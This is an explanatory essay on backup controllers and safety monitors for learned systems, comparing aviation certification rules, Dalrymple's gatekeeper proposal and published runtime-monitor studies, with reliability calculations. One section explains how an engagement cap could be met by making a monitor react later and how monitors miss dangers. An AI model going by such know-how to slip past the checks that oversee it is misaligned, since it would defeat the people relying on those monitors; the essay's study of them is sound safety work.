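Another plausible origin is the writing on guaranteed safe AI, an approach in which researchers try to quantify the probability that an AI system will cause harm. Its supporters often borrow ideas from aviation, and some of them propose a backup controller. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) makes the case for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One of the programme's objectives is to train controllers that perform well in typical situations, together with a "backup" policy that takes over when the safety check on the high-performance controller fails. The backup should satisfy the safety specification in a wider range of situations, but may perform worse at the task. The objective doesn't specify how often the backup may take over.

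Dalrymple explained the handover in more detail in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*. He imagines a large neural network as the primary controller, a much smaller one as the backup, and a "gatekeeper" as the monitor. Like the monitor in a Simplex design, the gatekeeper checks one step ahead, but it estimates the probability that the primary's next action will leave the system unable to recover. If the probability is too high, the backup takes over. The system can still recover at that point, because the check at the previous step had shown that it would be able to. The same argument applies at each later step, so a system that starts in a recoverable state will very probably stay in one.

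The scheme needs a numerical limit on the risk of each action the gatekeeper allows, rather than on how often the backup takes over. If each allowed action has a probability of at most *ε* of making the situation unrecoverable, the total probability over *n* steps is at most *nε*. A gatekeeper that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks in an hour, so *ε* would have to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the hourly risk from the primary's actions below 10⁻⁹. A primary controller that proposed a dangerous action every few seconds could still meet this limit, because the gatekeeper would reject each proposal and the backup would be in control most of the time.

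In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ammann gives a second reason to switch to a backup. After deployment, people keep comparing events with the predictions of the system's model. If the two start to diverge, the safety calculation rests on a faulty model, and the system should switch to a more conservative backup even without a specific danger. A count of backup takeovers would then include prediction failures as well as near misses.

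Ammann treats the acceptable level of risk as something for society to decide. In her example of a safety model that is too crude, a very simple model of toxicity would leave the safety of every chemical uncertain, so the advice would be to make none of them. This is like a backup controller that runs 100% of the time. It would prevent harm, but people would have no chemicals to use. A cap on backup use, if anyone adopted one, would therefore mainly be a standard for usefulness, and it would need a separate limit on harm.

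### Official limits of about one in a thousand

Aviation has official limits of about one in a thousand that someone could easily mistake for a limit on backup use. In the FAA's severity scale, for example, a minor failure condition may occur about once in a thousand flight hours, and a takeover that gave the crew slightly more work might fall into this class. This limit is a frequency per hour, so takeovers at that rate would add up to 0.1% of flight time only if each lasted a full hour. If each lasted ten seconds, they would take up about 0.0003% of flight time.

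The one-in-a-thousand cap on hidden failures looks even more like the claim, because the part that has failed unnoticed is often a backup.

Suppose a standby pump breaks on average once in a million hours, and only a special test can reveal the failure. The chance that the pump is broken is near zero after each test and grows by about one in a million every hour. If mechanics test it every 500 hours, the chance reaches 0.05% just before the next test. If they test it every 2,000 hours, the chance reaches 0.2%, which is too high.

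The cap limits the chance that the backup has failed without anyone knowing, whereas the claim is about how much of the time a working backup flies the aircraft. Someone who remembered only "backup" and "one in a thousand" could confuse the two, but there is no evidence that the figure arose this way.

The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. A backup that takes over every day is tested every day, so a fault in it is soon found, while a fault in one that almost never takes over could go unnoticed for months. A designer who improves the primary controller until the backup is rarely needed therefore has to schedule more tests of the backup, or the aircraft may lose some of the apparent gain in safety.

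Appendix K of CS-25, Europe's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, calculates time share in the same way. Some aircraft have systems that reduce the loads on the structure, for instance by moving the control surfaces in a gust. When such a system fails, the wings may have to bear larger loads. Appendix K multiplies the failure rate by the average time the aircraft spends in the failed state. If a system failed once in 10,000 hours and the aircraft then flew for an average of five hours before repair, the product would be 0.05%. This figure helps to determine how strong the structure must be when the system isn't working, and the required margin is larger for failures that are likely to be present more of the time. A manufacturer with a high product can therefore make the wing stronger, using the added strength as the backup.

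The FAA's flight-test guidance, AC 25-7, applies probabilities to the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loads in which an aircraft may fly. Under this guidance, how well an aircraft must still handle depends on the combined probability of being outside the normal part of that range, having a failure and meeting rough air. The probability of being outside the normal envelope isn't a limit on backup use either, because the primary controller can be in full command there and a backup can take over well inside the normal envelope.

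### Engine shutdowns far from an airport

Engines are the clearest case of regulators limiting how often a backup is needed. A jet with two engines can fly on one, and regulators have long wanted it to be able to reach an airport before the second one stops. *Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (2023) recounts that the 60-minute rule of 1953 limited how far from an airport a twin-engine aircraft could be along its planned route. Later rules for extended operations, known as ETOPS, let approved twins fly farther from airports and take more direct routes across oceans. In return, regulators examine how often the engines on that type of aircraft shut down in flight, and they require a lower rate when the permitted diversion to an airport is longer.

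The same reasoning applies well to a second engine and a backup controller, even though the engine makes no decisions and has been running all along. The danger depends on how often the aircraft has to rely on its last engine and for how long each time.

Shutdown rates are usually given per engine hour, and a twin-engine aircraft accumulates two engine hours in every hour of flight. In an invented example, each engine shuts down once per 100,000 engine hours, and an airline has 50 twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year. The fleet accumulates 200,000 flight hours and 400,000 engine hours a year, so the airline should expect four shutdowns a year.

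If the engines fail independently at a rate *r* per hour and a diversion takes *T* hours, the rate at which an aircraft loses both engines is roughly

2*r* × *rT* = 2*r*²*T* per flight hour.

The risk of losing both engines is the rate at which either engine stops multiplied by the chance that the other stops during the diversion. At one shutdown per 100,000 engine hours, this is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour for a one-hour diversion and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a three-hour diversion. To bring the three-hour risk down to the one-hour level, the engines would have to improve to about one shutdown per 173,000 engine hours. Tripling the diversion time requires engines only about 1.7 times as reliable because the risk is proportional to the diversion time but to the square of the shutdown rate.

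ETOPS limits both how often engines shut down and how long an aircraft may fly on one engine, so it indirectly limits the share of time spent on one engine. In the example with three-hour diversions and one shutdown per 50,000 flight hours, that share is at most 0.006%, about a seventeenth of the 0.1% in the claim.

If the same aircraft spent 0.1% of its flight time on one engine, and each diversion lasted three hours, it would have one shutdown every 3,000 flight hours, or every 6,000 engine hours. The rate of losing both engines would then be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, roughly 170 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. So 0.1% is much too high, at least for engines on long ocean flights.

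The formula's weakest assumption is that engines fail independently. In the "Miracle on the Hudson", birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and Captain Sullenberger landed on the river after considering nearby landing sites. A low rate of single-engine shutdowns is little reassurance against an event like this. *Backup Plan Constrained Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* cites the accident as a reason to change how automated vehicles plan their routes. It proposes that the planner should both avoid collisions and prefer paths that keep alternative destinations within reach. This doesn't make a double failure less likely, but it gives the vehicle somewhere to go if one happens.

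### Counting takeovers on real aircraft

The claim might at least fairly describe current practice if backups were in command about 0.1% of the time on aircraft that regulators already accept. This is hard to check because people count different kinds of events for different aircraft.

Collision-avoidance systems warn pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tell them how to get clear. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre, so the system never takes command and its share of flight time is zero. Advisories per flight hour are therefore not an engagement frequency, though they resemble one. Counting the whole period during which the pilot follows the advice would give a larger time share.

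A further backup can also stand behind the first. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, added a fallback controller to ACAS X, the FAA's next-generation collision-avoidance system. They divide the possible situations into four regions:

- In a *safeable* situation, there is still time to wait for the next check and start a safe manoeuvre then.
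- In a *critical* one, a safe manoeuvre exists, but it has to start now.
- In an *unsafe* one, no available manoeuvre is guaranteed to work, although the aircraft may still escape.
- In a *fail* situation, the violation of safety has already happened or is unavoidable.

The fallback controller leaves ACAS X alone while the situation is safeable. If the situation is critical and ACAS X isn't following a safe plan, the fallback orders one that the researchers have proved safe under their assumptions. If the situation is already unsafe, the fallback looks for the plan that comes closest to meeting the safety requirement. ACAS X is thus a backup for the crew and the primary controller for the fallback. In a single encounter, ACAS X might overrule the crew and the fallback might then overrule ACAS X, which an analyst could count as one engagement or two.

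The model also includes pilot response time. If the designer assumes slower pilots, more situations become critical early, and the fallback has to step in sooner. Two versions of the system could therefore have different engagement rates in identical traffic just because their designers assumed different response times.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 gets attention for rescues like the one over Arizona in 2016. Calculating how often the system engages would also require counting the times it pulled up when the pilot would have done so anyway, and the hours flown by jets with the system switched on. Even a complete rate would be a poor guide to what a learned primary controller might need from a backup. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* points out that the system contains no machine learning, and the primary controller it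 backs up is a trained fighter pilot. A neural network might need rescuing much more often, or in situations that pilots never get into.

The computers on fly-by-wire airliners follow rules, called control laws, to turn the pilot's movements of the stick or wheel into movements of the control surfaces. They can revert to simpler laws, usually because a sensor or computer has failed. The pilot remains in charge but may lose some of the automatic protection against stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Reversion can last until landing, so even rare events can add up to a noticeable share of flight time. The rate mostly reflects how reliable the equipment is, so it is weak evidence of how often a working primary controller makes a dangerous decision, which is what people want to know about a learned controller.

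The closest match to an AI primary controller with a trusted backup is the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. In late 2022, the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) let machine-learning software fly it, and in September 2023 it flew a dogfight against a human pilot. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft relied on a system first proven in the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the jet and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, called the experience "disconcerting" because the situation seems to keep getting worse for a moment before it improves.

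No trip rate for the AI flights appears to be public. It would probably depend heavily on what the testers were trying to do, since a dogfight deliberately takes an aircraft close to its limits. Suppose the software tripped three times in a 90-minute flight, and the safety pilot gave it back the controls two minutes after each trip. The backup would have been in command for 6.7% of the flight, 67 times the supposed limit. Yet Gray told The Air Current that all the AI flight tests were "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. A high time share can be acceptable when a proven system and an expert pilot are behind the software and nobody is depending on the software to finish the flight.

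This fits the second half of the claim, that early deployments get more leeway. But the X-62A was a research aircraft with a professional pilot in the cockpit, and its testers accepted trips as part of the work, so this is weak support for giving the same leeway to a vehicle carrying members of the public.

### How a cap could backfire

If a regulator adopted a 0.1% limit, some aircraft might become more dangerous. A manufacturer whose backup was in command 0.2% of the time could try to meet the limit by improving the primary controller, which might take years, or by setting the monitor to react later, which might take an afternoon. The second change would reduce the safety margin.

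Reacting late can be a reasonable design choice. The designers of the F-16 system made it react late so that pilots wouldn't switch it off, and the controller by Kouskoulas and colleagues also waits until the last moment at which a safe intervention is available. But the later a system acts, the more it depends on its model of its own aircraft and of other aircraft. The proofs for the ACAS X fallback controller hold only while the other aircraft stays within the range of behavior that the researchers assumed. If it turns harder than that, a few more seconds of warning could prevent a collision.

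The manufacturer could also shorten each engagement by returning control to the primary controller sooner. If the primary then steers back towards the same danger, the backup will engage more often, with a chance of something going wrong each time, even though its share of flight time may still fall.

Engine shutdown limits are harder to game in this way. A crew might be tempted to keep a damaged engine running to protect the airline's record, but a manufacturer can't adjust a threshold to change whether an engine has stopped. With a monitor, the manufacturer decides what counts as danger. Before accepting a low share of flight time on the backup as good news, a regulator would need to know where the monitor's threshold was and how many dangerous situations it had missed.

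## What an engagement rate shows about safety

A machine with a backup controller can crash because the backup fails when the monitor calls it, or because the monitor misses a danger and never calls it. Adding the two gives the accident rate:

*A* = *f* × *q* + *m*

Here *f* is the number of engagements per hour, *q* is the probability of failure on demand, and *m* is the hourly rate of accidents from dangers the monitor missed. An engagement count gives only *f*.

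If a drone's backup engages once every 50 hours and fails in one engagement out of 10,000, failed engagements cause two accidents per million hours. If the monitor also misses one fatal danger every 100,000 hours, those misses cause ten more. A backup that never failed would then prevent only two of the twelve accidents.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model for cars in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. In their model, a car may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. A fast car between junctions that overlooks a hazard either notices it or crashes after 0.8 seconds on average. Some hazards pass without the car doing anything, for instance because the vehicle ahead speeds up again. The term *m* should therefore include only the missed hazards that end in accidents. Late detection affects *q* instead,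 because it leaves the backup less time to act.

### What a 0.1% time share asks of the backup

A backup controller that is engaged 0.1% of the time flies the aircraft for an average of 3.6 seconds per flight hour. Suppose the aircraft must meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition, and its monitor never misses a case where the backup is needed. The highest acceptable probability that the backup fails when engaged is then 10⁻⁹ divided by the number of engagements per flight hour. For a given share of time, that number depends on how long each engagement lasts.

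| Length of each engagement | Engagements per flight hour | Highest acceptable failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.36 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 360 million |
| 6 minutes | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million |
| 2 hours | 0.0005 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 500,000 |

The backup that engages for ten seconds at a time has to be 36 times as reliable per engagement as the one that engages for six minutes, even though both fly 0.1% of the time. If missed dangers account for half of the failure limit, every figure in the last column halves.

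*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined how far engineers can demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini thought that infrequent long outages of air traffic control computers were probably less dangerous than frequent short ones, so it would be wise to look at the rate of incidents as well as total downtime.

Time share matters more if the backup tends to fail while it is flying than if it tends to fail at the handover. Suppose a backup always takes over correctly but then crashes once per million hours in command. At a time share of 0.1%, it causes 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour, whether it flies in ten-second bursts or two-hour stretches. An aircraft on its last engine is in this position, because the danger grows with every minute of the diversion. A system that pulls a jet away from the ground is closer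 to the opposite case, since nearly all the risk is in the first few seconds. A designer needs both numbers:

accidents from the backup = *f* × (failures per handover) + (time share) × (failures per hour in command).

### A low count with a bad monitor

This invented example compares two monitors on the same vehicle. The primary controller gets into real danger ten times per thousand hours, and every danger a monitor misses ends in an accident.

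| | Lax monitor | Cautious monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught | 90% | 99.9% |
| False alarms per 1,000 hours | 0 | 1,000 |
| Engagements per 1,000 hours | 9 | 1,010 |
| Accidents per million hours if the backup fails once in a million engagements | 1,000 | 11 |
| Accidents per million hours if the backup fails once in a thousand engagements | 1,009 | 1,020 |

With the better backup, the vehicle that engages it 112 times as often has about one-ninetieth as many accidents. Someone who saw only the engagement counts would pick the more dangerous vehicle. With the worse backup, the cautious monitor's advantage disappears, because its thousand false alarms give the backup a thousand extra chances to fail.

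The last row may give false alarms too much weight, because a backup that takes over in a safe situation usually has an easy job. But the takeover can itself create a danger. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give the example of a delivery drone that lands whenever its camera system becomes unreliable. If it descends from wherever it is, it may come down in trees or on a road. They have the primary controller plan a route from which the drone can always reach a safe landing area without the camera system.

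The engagement rate also depends on how large a camera error the engineers design the drone to tolerate in normal flight. The more error they allow for, the farther the drone stays from obstacles and the less often it needs to land. Two drones with identical cameras could therefore have very different engagement rates, and the one with fewer engagements might just keep a greater distance from obstacles.

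### How much backups intervene in tests

In some published tests of automated vehicles, the backup is in control for far more than the claimed 0.1% of the time. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in San Francisco of a car with a learned driving system and hand-written rules as the backup. The rules reject any planned path that would hit something, break a traffic law or demand more than the car can physically do, and replace it with the most similar acceptable path. Over more than 150 miles with safety drivers aboard, the rules were in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

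Vitelli and colleagues also ran the learned system in simulation with and without the rules. The rules cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per thousand miles, so many of the interventions must have been useful. They also made the car more passive, and it fell well behind the pace of the recorded human driver 277 times per thousand miles, up from about 214. The car still had about one collision every 217 miles, although they counted coming within five centimetres of something as a collision. Some failures remained because the rules didn't keep the car far enough from the edge of its lane or fully allow for how unpredictable other drivers are.

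One safety filter can intervene less often than another and still keep a car safer. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several filters for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Each filter was tested over 2,400 simulated drives. A conventional filter changed the controller's command in 8.11% of time steps and kept the required distance for the whole drive in 74.4% of drives. The paper's own filter changed the command in 6.63% of steps and kept the distance for the whole drive in 94.3% of drives. It adds a safety margin based on how wrong its predictions have been. In a test with everything else held fixed, adding such a margin raised the share of safe drives by about 4.5 percentage points.

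The results also include three versions of the new filter, which intervened in 6.51%, 6.63% and 6.77% of steps and were safe in 88.9%, 94.3% and 95.3% of drives, respectively. The versions that intervened more often were safer, the opposite of the pattern in the comparison with the conventional filter. None of the filters had a collision, so the drives show how well each one kept its distance, not how many crashes it would prevent.

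Too much caution can also stop a machine from doing its job. Kim and Kim (2026), in *KEPT*, flew simulated drones through a tunnel with and without fog, using a filter that kept them out of a calculated danger zone along the walls. In two sets of flights, the filter changed 6.3% and 5.7% of commands. In 5.4% and 4.6% of control periods, it found no command that met its conditions, so it braked as hard as it could, and its safety condition held every time. But across all the systems they compared, 201 flights ran out of time, 189 of them with the drone at a standstill. Fifteen flights with the proposed system never got a plan accepted, because every route from the starting point passed too close to the danger zone.

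These percentages don't show how many interventions were needless. Replaying each one in simulation with the backup switched off can show whether an accident would have followed. If 950 of 1,000 replays end safely, the backup was needed in about 50 cases. Intervening in the other 950 may still have been correct, because a 5% chance of a crash may be enough to justify it.

### When the primary and the backup fail together

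Multiplying *f* by *q* gives the right answer only if *q* is estimated from situations in which the primary actually needs the backup. A backup can do well in ordinary tests and still fail in those situations.

In an invented example, a vehicle spends 1% of its time in fog. In clear weather, the primary needs the backup once every 1,000 hours, and the backup fails once in a million engagements. In fog, the primary needs the backup once every ten hours, and the backup fails once in a thousand engagements. If an engineer ran 99% of the backup's tests in clear weather and 1% in fog, the average failure probability would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per engagement. Multiplying this by the average engagement frequency of about 0.002 per hour would give 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour. The true rate is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly 46 times higher, because about half of all engagements and nearly all failed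 ones happen in fog.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem for separately written programs that do the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers shared no work and made no mistakes in common.

Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the versions failed in 0.07% of cases on average, but failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini write that such experiments still suggest that using different versions improves reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

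Shared equipment can be worse than shared difficulty. If a faulty altitude sensor both leads the primary controller into danger and keeps the backup from detecting the danger, the backup fails in every engagement that the fault causes. A sensor that fails this way once per million hours adds 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The backup's good record in other engagements wouldn't reduce this rate.

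### Many calls at once

The same weather can also affect many vehicles at once. Sinha and colleagues simulated 20 runs of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, steered by a neural network trained only on data from clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into each run, the network's estimates of the aircraft's position immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. If 20 real aircraft had been using that network at one airport, they would all have needed their backups within seconds of each other.

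This matters most when vehicles share a backup, such as a small team of remote drivers who can take control. If 1,000 vehicles each spend 0.1% of their time under a remote driver, then on average one is under remote control at any moment. If the vehicles need help independently of one another, a team of five is too small about 0.06% of the time, or around five hours a year.

Suppose a sudden storm makes a tenth of the vehicles call at once. The five drivers can answer only five of the 100 calls at first, so 95 vehicles have to wait. If each vehicle needs six minutes of help, the storm adds ten hours to the roughly 8,800 that the fleet spends under remote control in a year of continuous operation. The yearly time share rises only from 0.1% to 0.1001%, which is too small a change for anyone to notice the problem. A vehicle may be able to wait for help if it can stop safely by itself, but not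 if it needs a person within seconds.

### Human backups who get out of practice

Better primary controllers give human backups fewer chances to practise. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) who had each done more than 2,000 procedures. After working with AI assistance, they found adenomas, a type of growth, in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, and other researchers have disputed that the AI caused the decline.

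Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, has a simple model of this problem. It calculates the share of cases that a professional has to work through personally, rather than just approve, to keep their skills from declining:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

In this formula, *π* is how often the AI fails, *γ* is how fast skill fades, and *φ* is how quickly people learn from the AI's failures. For radiology, Bauer assumes a failure rate of 10% and finds that the radiologist must do 92% of the work. For software development, with a failure rate of 30% and different values for the other terms, the required share is 75%. If the AI in radiology failed only once in a thousand cases, the radiologist would have to do about 99.9% of the work under the same formula.

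That result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and a safety driver could practise takeovers on a test track. The model therefore applies much better to human backups who get no deliberate practice than to those who train regularly.

Skill loss has to be large to cancel the benefit of a better primary controller. If engagements became ten times rarer and the human became 20% more likely to fail in each one, accidents from failed engagements would still fall about eightfold. The gain would disappear only if the human became ten times as likely to fail. This could happen to someone who was skilled at first but has never practised since, especially if they have to work out what is going on after hours of doing nothing.

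### How many safe hours prove a limit

A fleet with no accidents so far may be very safe, or it may just not have operated for long enough. The rule of three says how much a clean record proves. If accidents happen randomly at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of having none in *n* hours is

*e*⁻ʳⁿ.

This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a machine runs for *n* hours without an accident, one can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below 3/*n*, in the sense that a machine with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without one.

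To show an accident rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without an accident. One aircraft flying continuously would take about 342,000 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years. One accident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The same fleet could show a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure condition, in about five weeks.

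The same calculation applies to miles. To show a death rate below one per 100 million miles, automated cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need nearly 14 years. Popov and colleagues say that proving safety through trial driving before mass deployment is impractical because of the cost and possibly the risk to the public. Driving 150 miles without a crash, about the length of the San Francisco test, would show only that the crash rate was below one per 50 miles.

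Butler and Finelli made this argument about flight software. They considered a limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to occur with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that manufacturers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

They also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the limit after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The later bugs are hard to find and do little harm because they rarely cause a failure.

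Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They started with an observer who knows nothing about a program and updated that observer's beliefs as the program ran. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give it only a 50:50 chance of getting through the next 1,000. To give it the same chance of getting through a billion hours, the observer would first need to see a billion without a failure.

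Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that limits of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted their original paper. They thought such limits were meaningful. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, which is reasonable to ask for when an aircraft has many critical systems. They objected that nobody could show that complex software met the limit.

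Regulators have approved software without a measured failure rate. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Approval relied on development assurance and redundancy.

A clean record also applies to only one version of the software in one environment. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't seems to be to run the new version for a long time without trouble. A company that updates its driving software every month can't simply add up the miles from all the versions, because that assumes no update made the car worse.

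### Testing the backup and the monitor separately

Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he adds, a manufacturer that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

A backup controller is a promising candidate because it works for only a small part of the time. Testers can skip the thousands of uneventful hours between engagements and test the engagements themselves. By the rule of three, they need three divided by the acceptable failure on demand. At a time share of 0.1% and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this means about 1.1 billion ten-second engagements or 30 million six-minute ones. Both add up to three million hours of backup operation. In general, the number of hours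 is

3 × (time share) / (accident limit per hour).

Time share is useful for working out how much testing the backup needs. At a time share of 0.1%, testing the backup alone takes a thousandth of the time that testing the whole machine would. That is still three million hours of flying, but 1,000 simulations running at ten times normal speed would cover 10,000 hours of backup operation every hour and finish in about two weeks.

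Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing can work for a system that rarely receives inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs per second to 32 years for one with an input every hour. They doubt that this would help with flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second. They also warn that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Checking is less of a problem for a backup whose job is to avoid a crash, since a simulator can easily detect one.

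Testing the monitor doesn't save time in the same way. Suppose real dangers arise once every 100 hours, and missed dangers may account for at most half of the 10⁻⁹ limit. The monitor may then miss only one danger in 20 million, so engineers need to see it detect 60 million in a row. That would take six billion hours of normal operation, as long as testing the whole machine against half the limit. Engineers would have to simulate most of the dangers, and they might leave out ones nobody had thought of.

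Several recent monitors and filters use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a safety margin from past errors. It makes few assumptions about what the errors look like, but with *n* examples, the standard version can't guarantee an error probability below 1/(*n* + 1). Zhou and colleagues used 500 examples and aimed for a margin that would cover the prediction error 90% of the time. The most they could have guaranteed with that sample was about 99.8%. Guaranteeing an error probability of one in a billion would take about a billion examples.

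Simulations also have to include the situations that the primary controller actually creates. If a manufacturer installs a better primary, the backup may engage less often but in harder situations, and the old tests then no longer give the right failure on demand. In the fog example, a new primary that never needed help in clear weather would halve the number of engagements and roughly double the backup's failure on demand, but the accident rate would hardly change.

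### The independence assumption

Engineers who test parts separately often multiply the results, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli show how hard independence is to check. Suppose several versions of a program each fail once per 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together at a rate on the order of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, engineers could test the versions side by side for 100 years and probably never see two fail together. They might then conclude that the failures were independent and underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of hundreds.

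One way around this is to estimate the probability that the backup has any dangerous design fault. Suppose engineers have proved a very simple backup correct and see only a one in a thousand chance that the proof is wrong or leaves something out. In the worst case, a faulty backup fails every time it engages. With one engagement every 100 hours, the expected accident rate from design faults in the backup is then at most 10⁻⁵ per hour, without any assumption about which engagements would go wrong. That rate could help with a moderate limit, but it is 10,000 times too high for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

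The proof also has to rest on an accurate description of the real machine and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies only to a formal description, so a flawless proof can still fail to cover a danger that the description left out. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for software that solved small, well-understood problems, but they said no such cases existed yet.

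### Near misses and prior confidence

Close calls provide evidence sooner than crashes because they are more common. If a fleet has 1,000 close calls for every crash, 100 close calls suggest about 0.1 crashes. This estimate can be wrong after the machine is changed, because the ratio may change too. In simulations by Vitelli and colleagues, the learned system alone had about 0.8 close calls per collision. Adding a rule-based backup raised that to nearly ten, because it cut collisions by 95% but close calls by only 40%. Estimating collisions from close calls with the old ratio would have given a figure about twelve times too high. If the ratio had fallen instead, the estimate would have been too low, and a dangerous machine could have looked safe.

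Engineers usually know something about a machine before its first trip, and Bayesian methods let them count that knowledge as evidence. But they can get almost any answer if they start with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that engineers who need a median time to failure of a million hours, and test for only a thousand, essentially have to believe in the million hours from the start. A good track record doesn't justify that much confidence either. If a development method has produced eight successful products out of eight, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will succeed.

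Conservative Bayesian inference limits how much the starting belief can help. Engineers state only what they can defend, and the method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits their statement. Suppose they are 90% sure that the accident rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and they want to show that it is below 10⁻⁹. The least favourable case puts the whole 90% at exactly 10⁻¹⁰ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁹, where a bad machine would be hardest to expose. After *t* hours without an accident, their confidence that the machine meets the limit is at least

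0.9*e*^(−10⁻¹⁰*t*) / (0.9*e*^(−10⁻¹⁰*t*) + 0.1*e*^(−10⁻⁹*t*)).

Confidence reaches 95% after about 830 million hours, compared with three billion under the rule of three. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need 277 years instead of 1,000 years. After the fleet's first year, confidence would have risen from 90% to 90.02%. For a limit of 10⁻⁵, with the starting belief scaled to match, the fleet would reach 95% in about ten days.

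The starting belief also has to be about a rate somewhat below the limit. If the engineers were 90% sure only that the rate was no higher than the limit of 10⁻⁹, then in the least favourable case good machines would have a rate just below the limit and bad machines a rate just above it. Both would be almost equally likely to have a clean record, so the guaranteed confidence would stay at 90% however long the fleet flew without an accident.

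## How regulators set the safety bar for automated vehicles

Road regulators ask whether an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver, while airline regulators start from a record of very few deaths. In 2017 Mike Sinnett, who was in charge of aeroplane development at Boeing, said that carmakers had to do better than 40,000 road deaths a year, but "we have to be as good as zero", according to The Air Current.

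This makes the road bar sound low. It is still hard to meet, because human drivers cover enormous distances between fatal crashes.

### From deaths per mile to deaths per hour

About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to an early estimate in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives a rate of only 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but the first months of the year tend to have fewer deaths per mile than the rest. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first six months, using the council's own method. The full-year rate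 of 1.10 is therefore the better one to use.

Aviation limits are per hour, so comparing the two requires an average speed, which the death statistics don't include.

| Assumed average speed | Deaths per hour of driving | Hours of driving per death |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 million |
| 30 mph | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 million |
| 40 mph | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 million |
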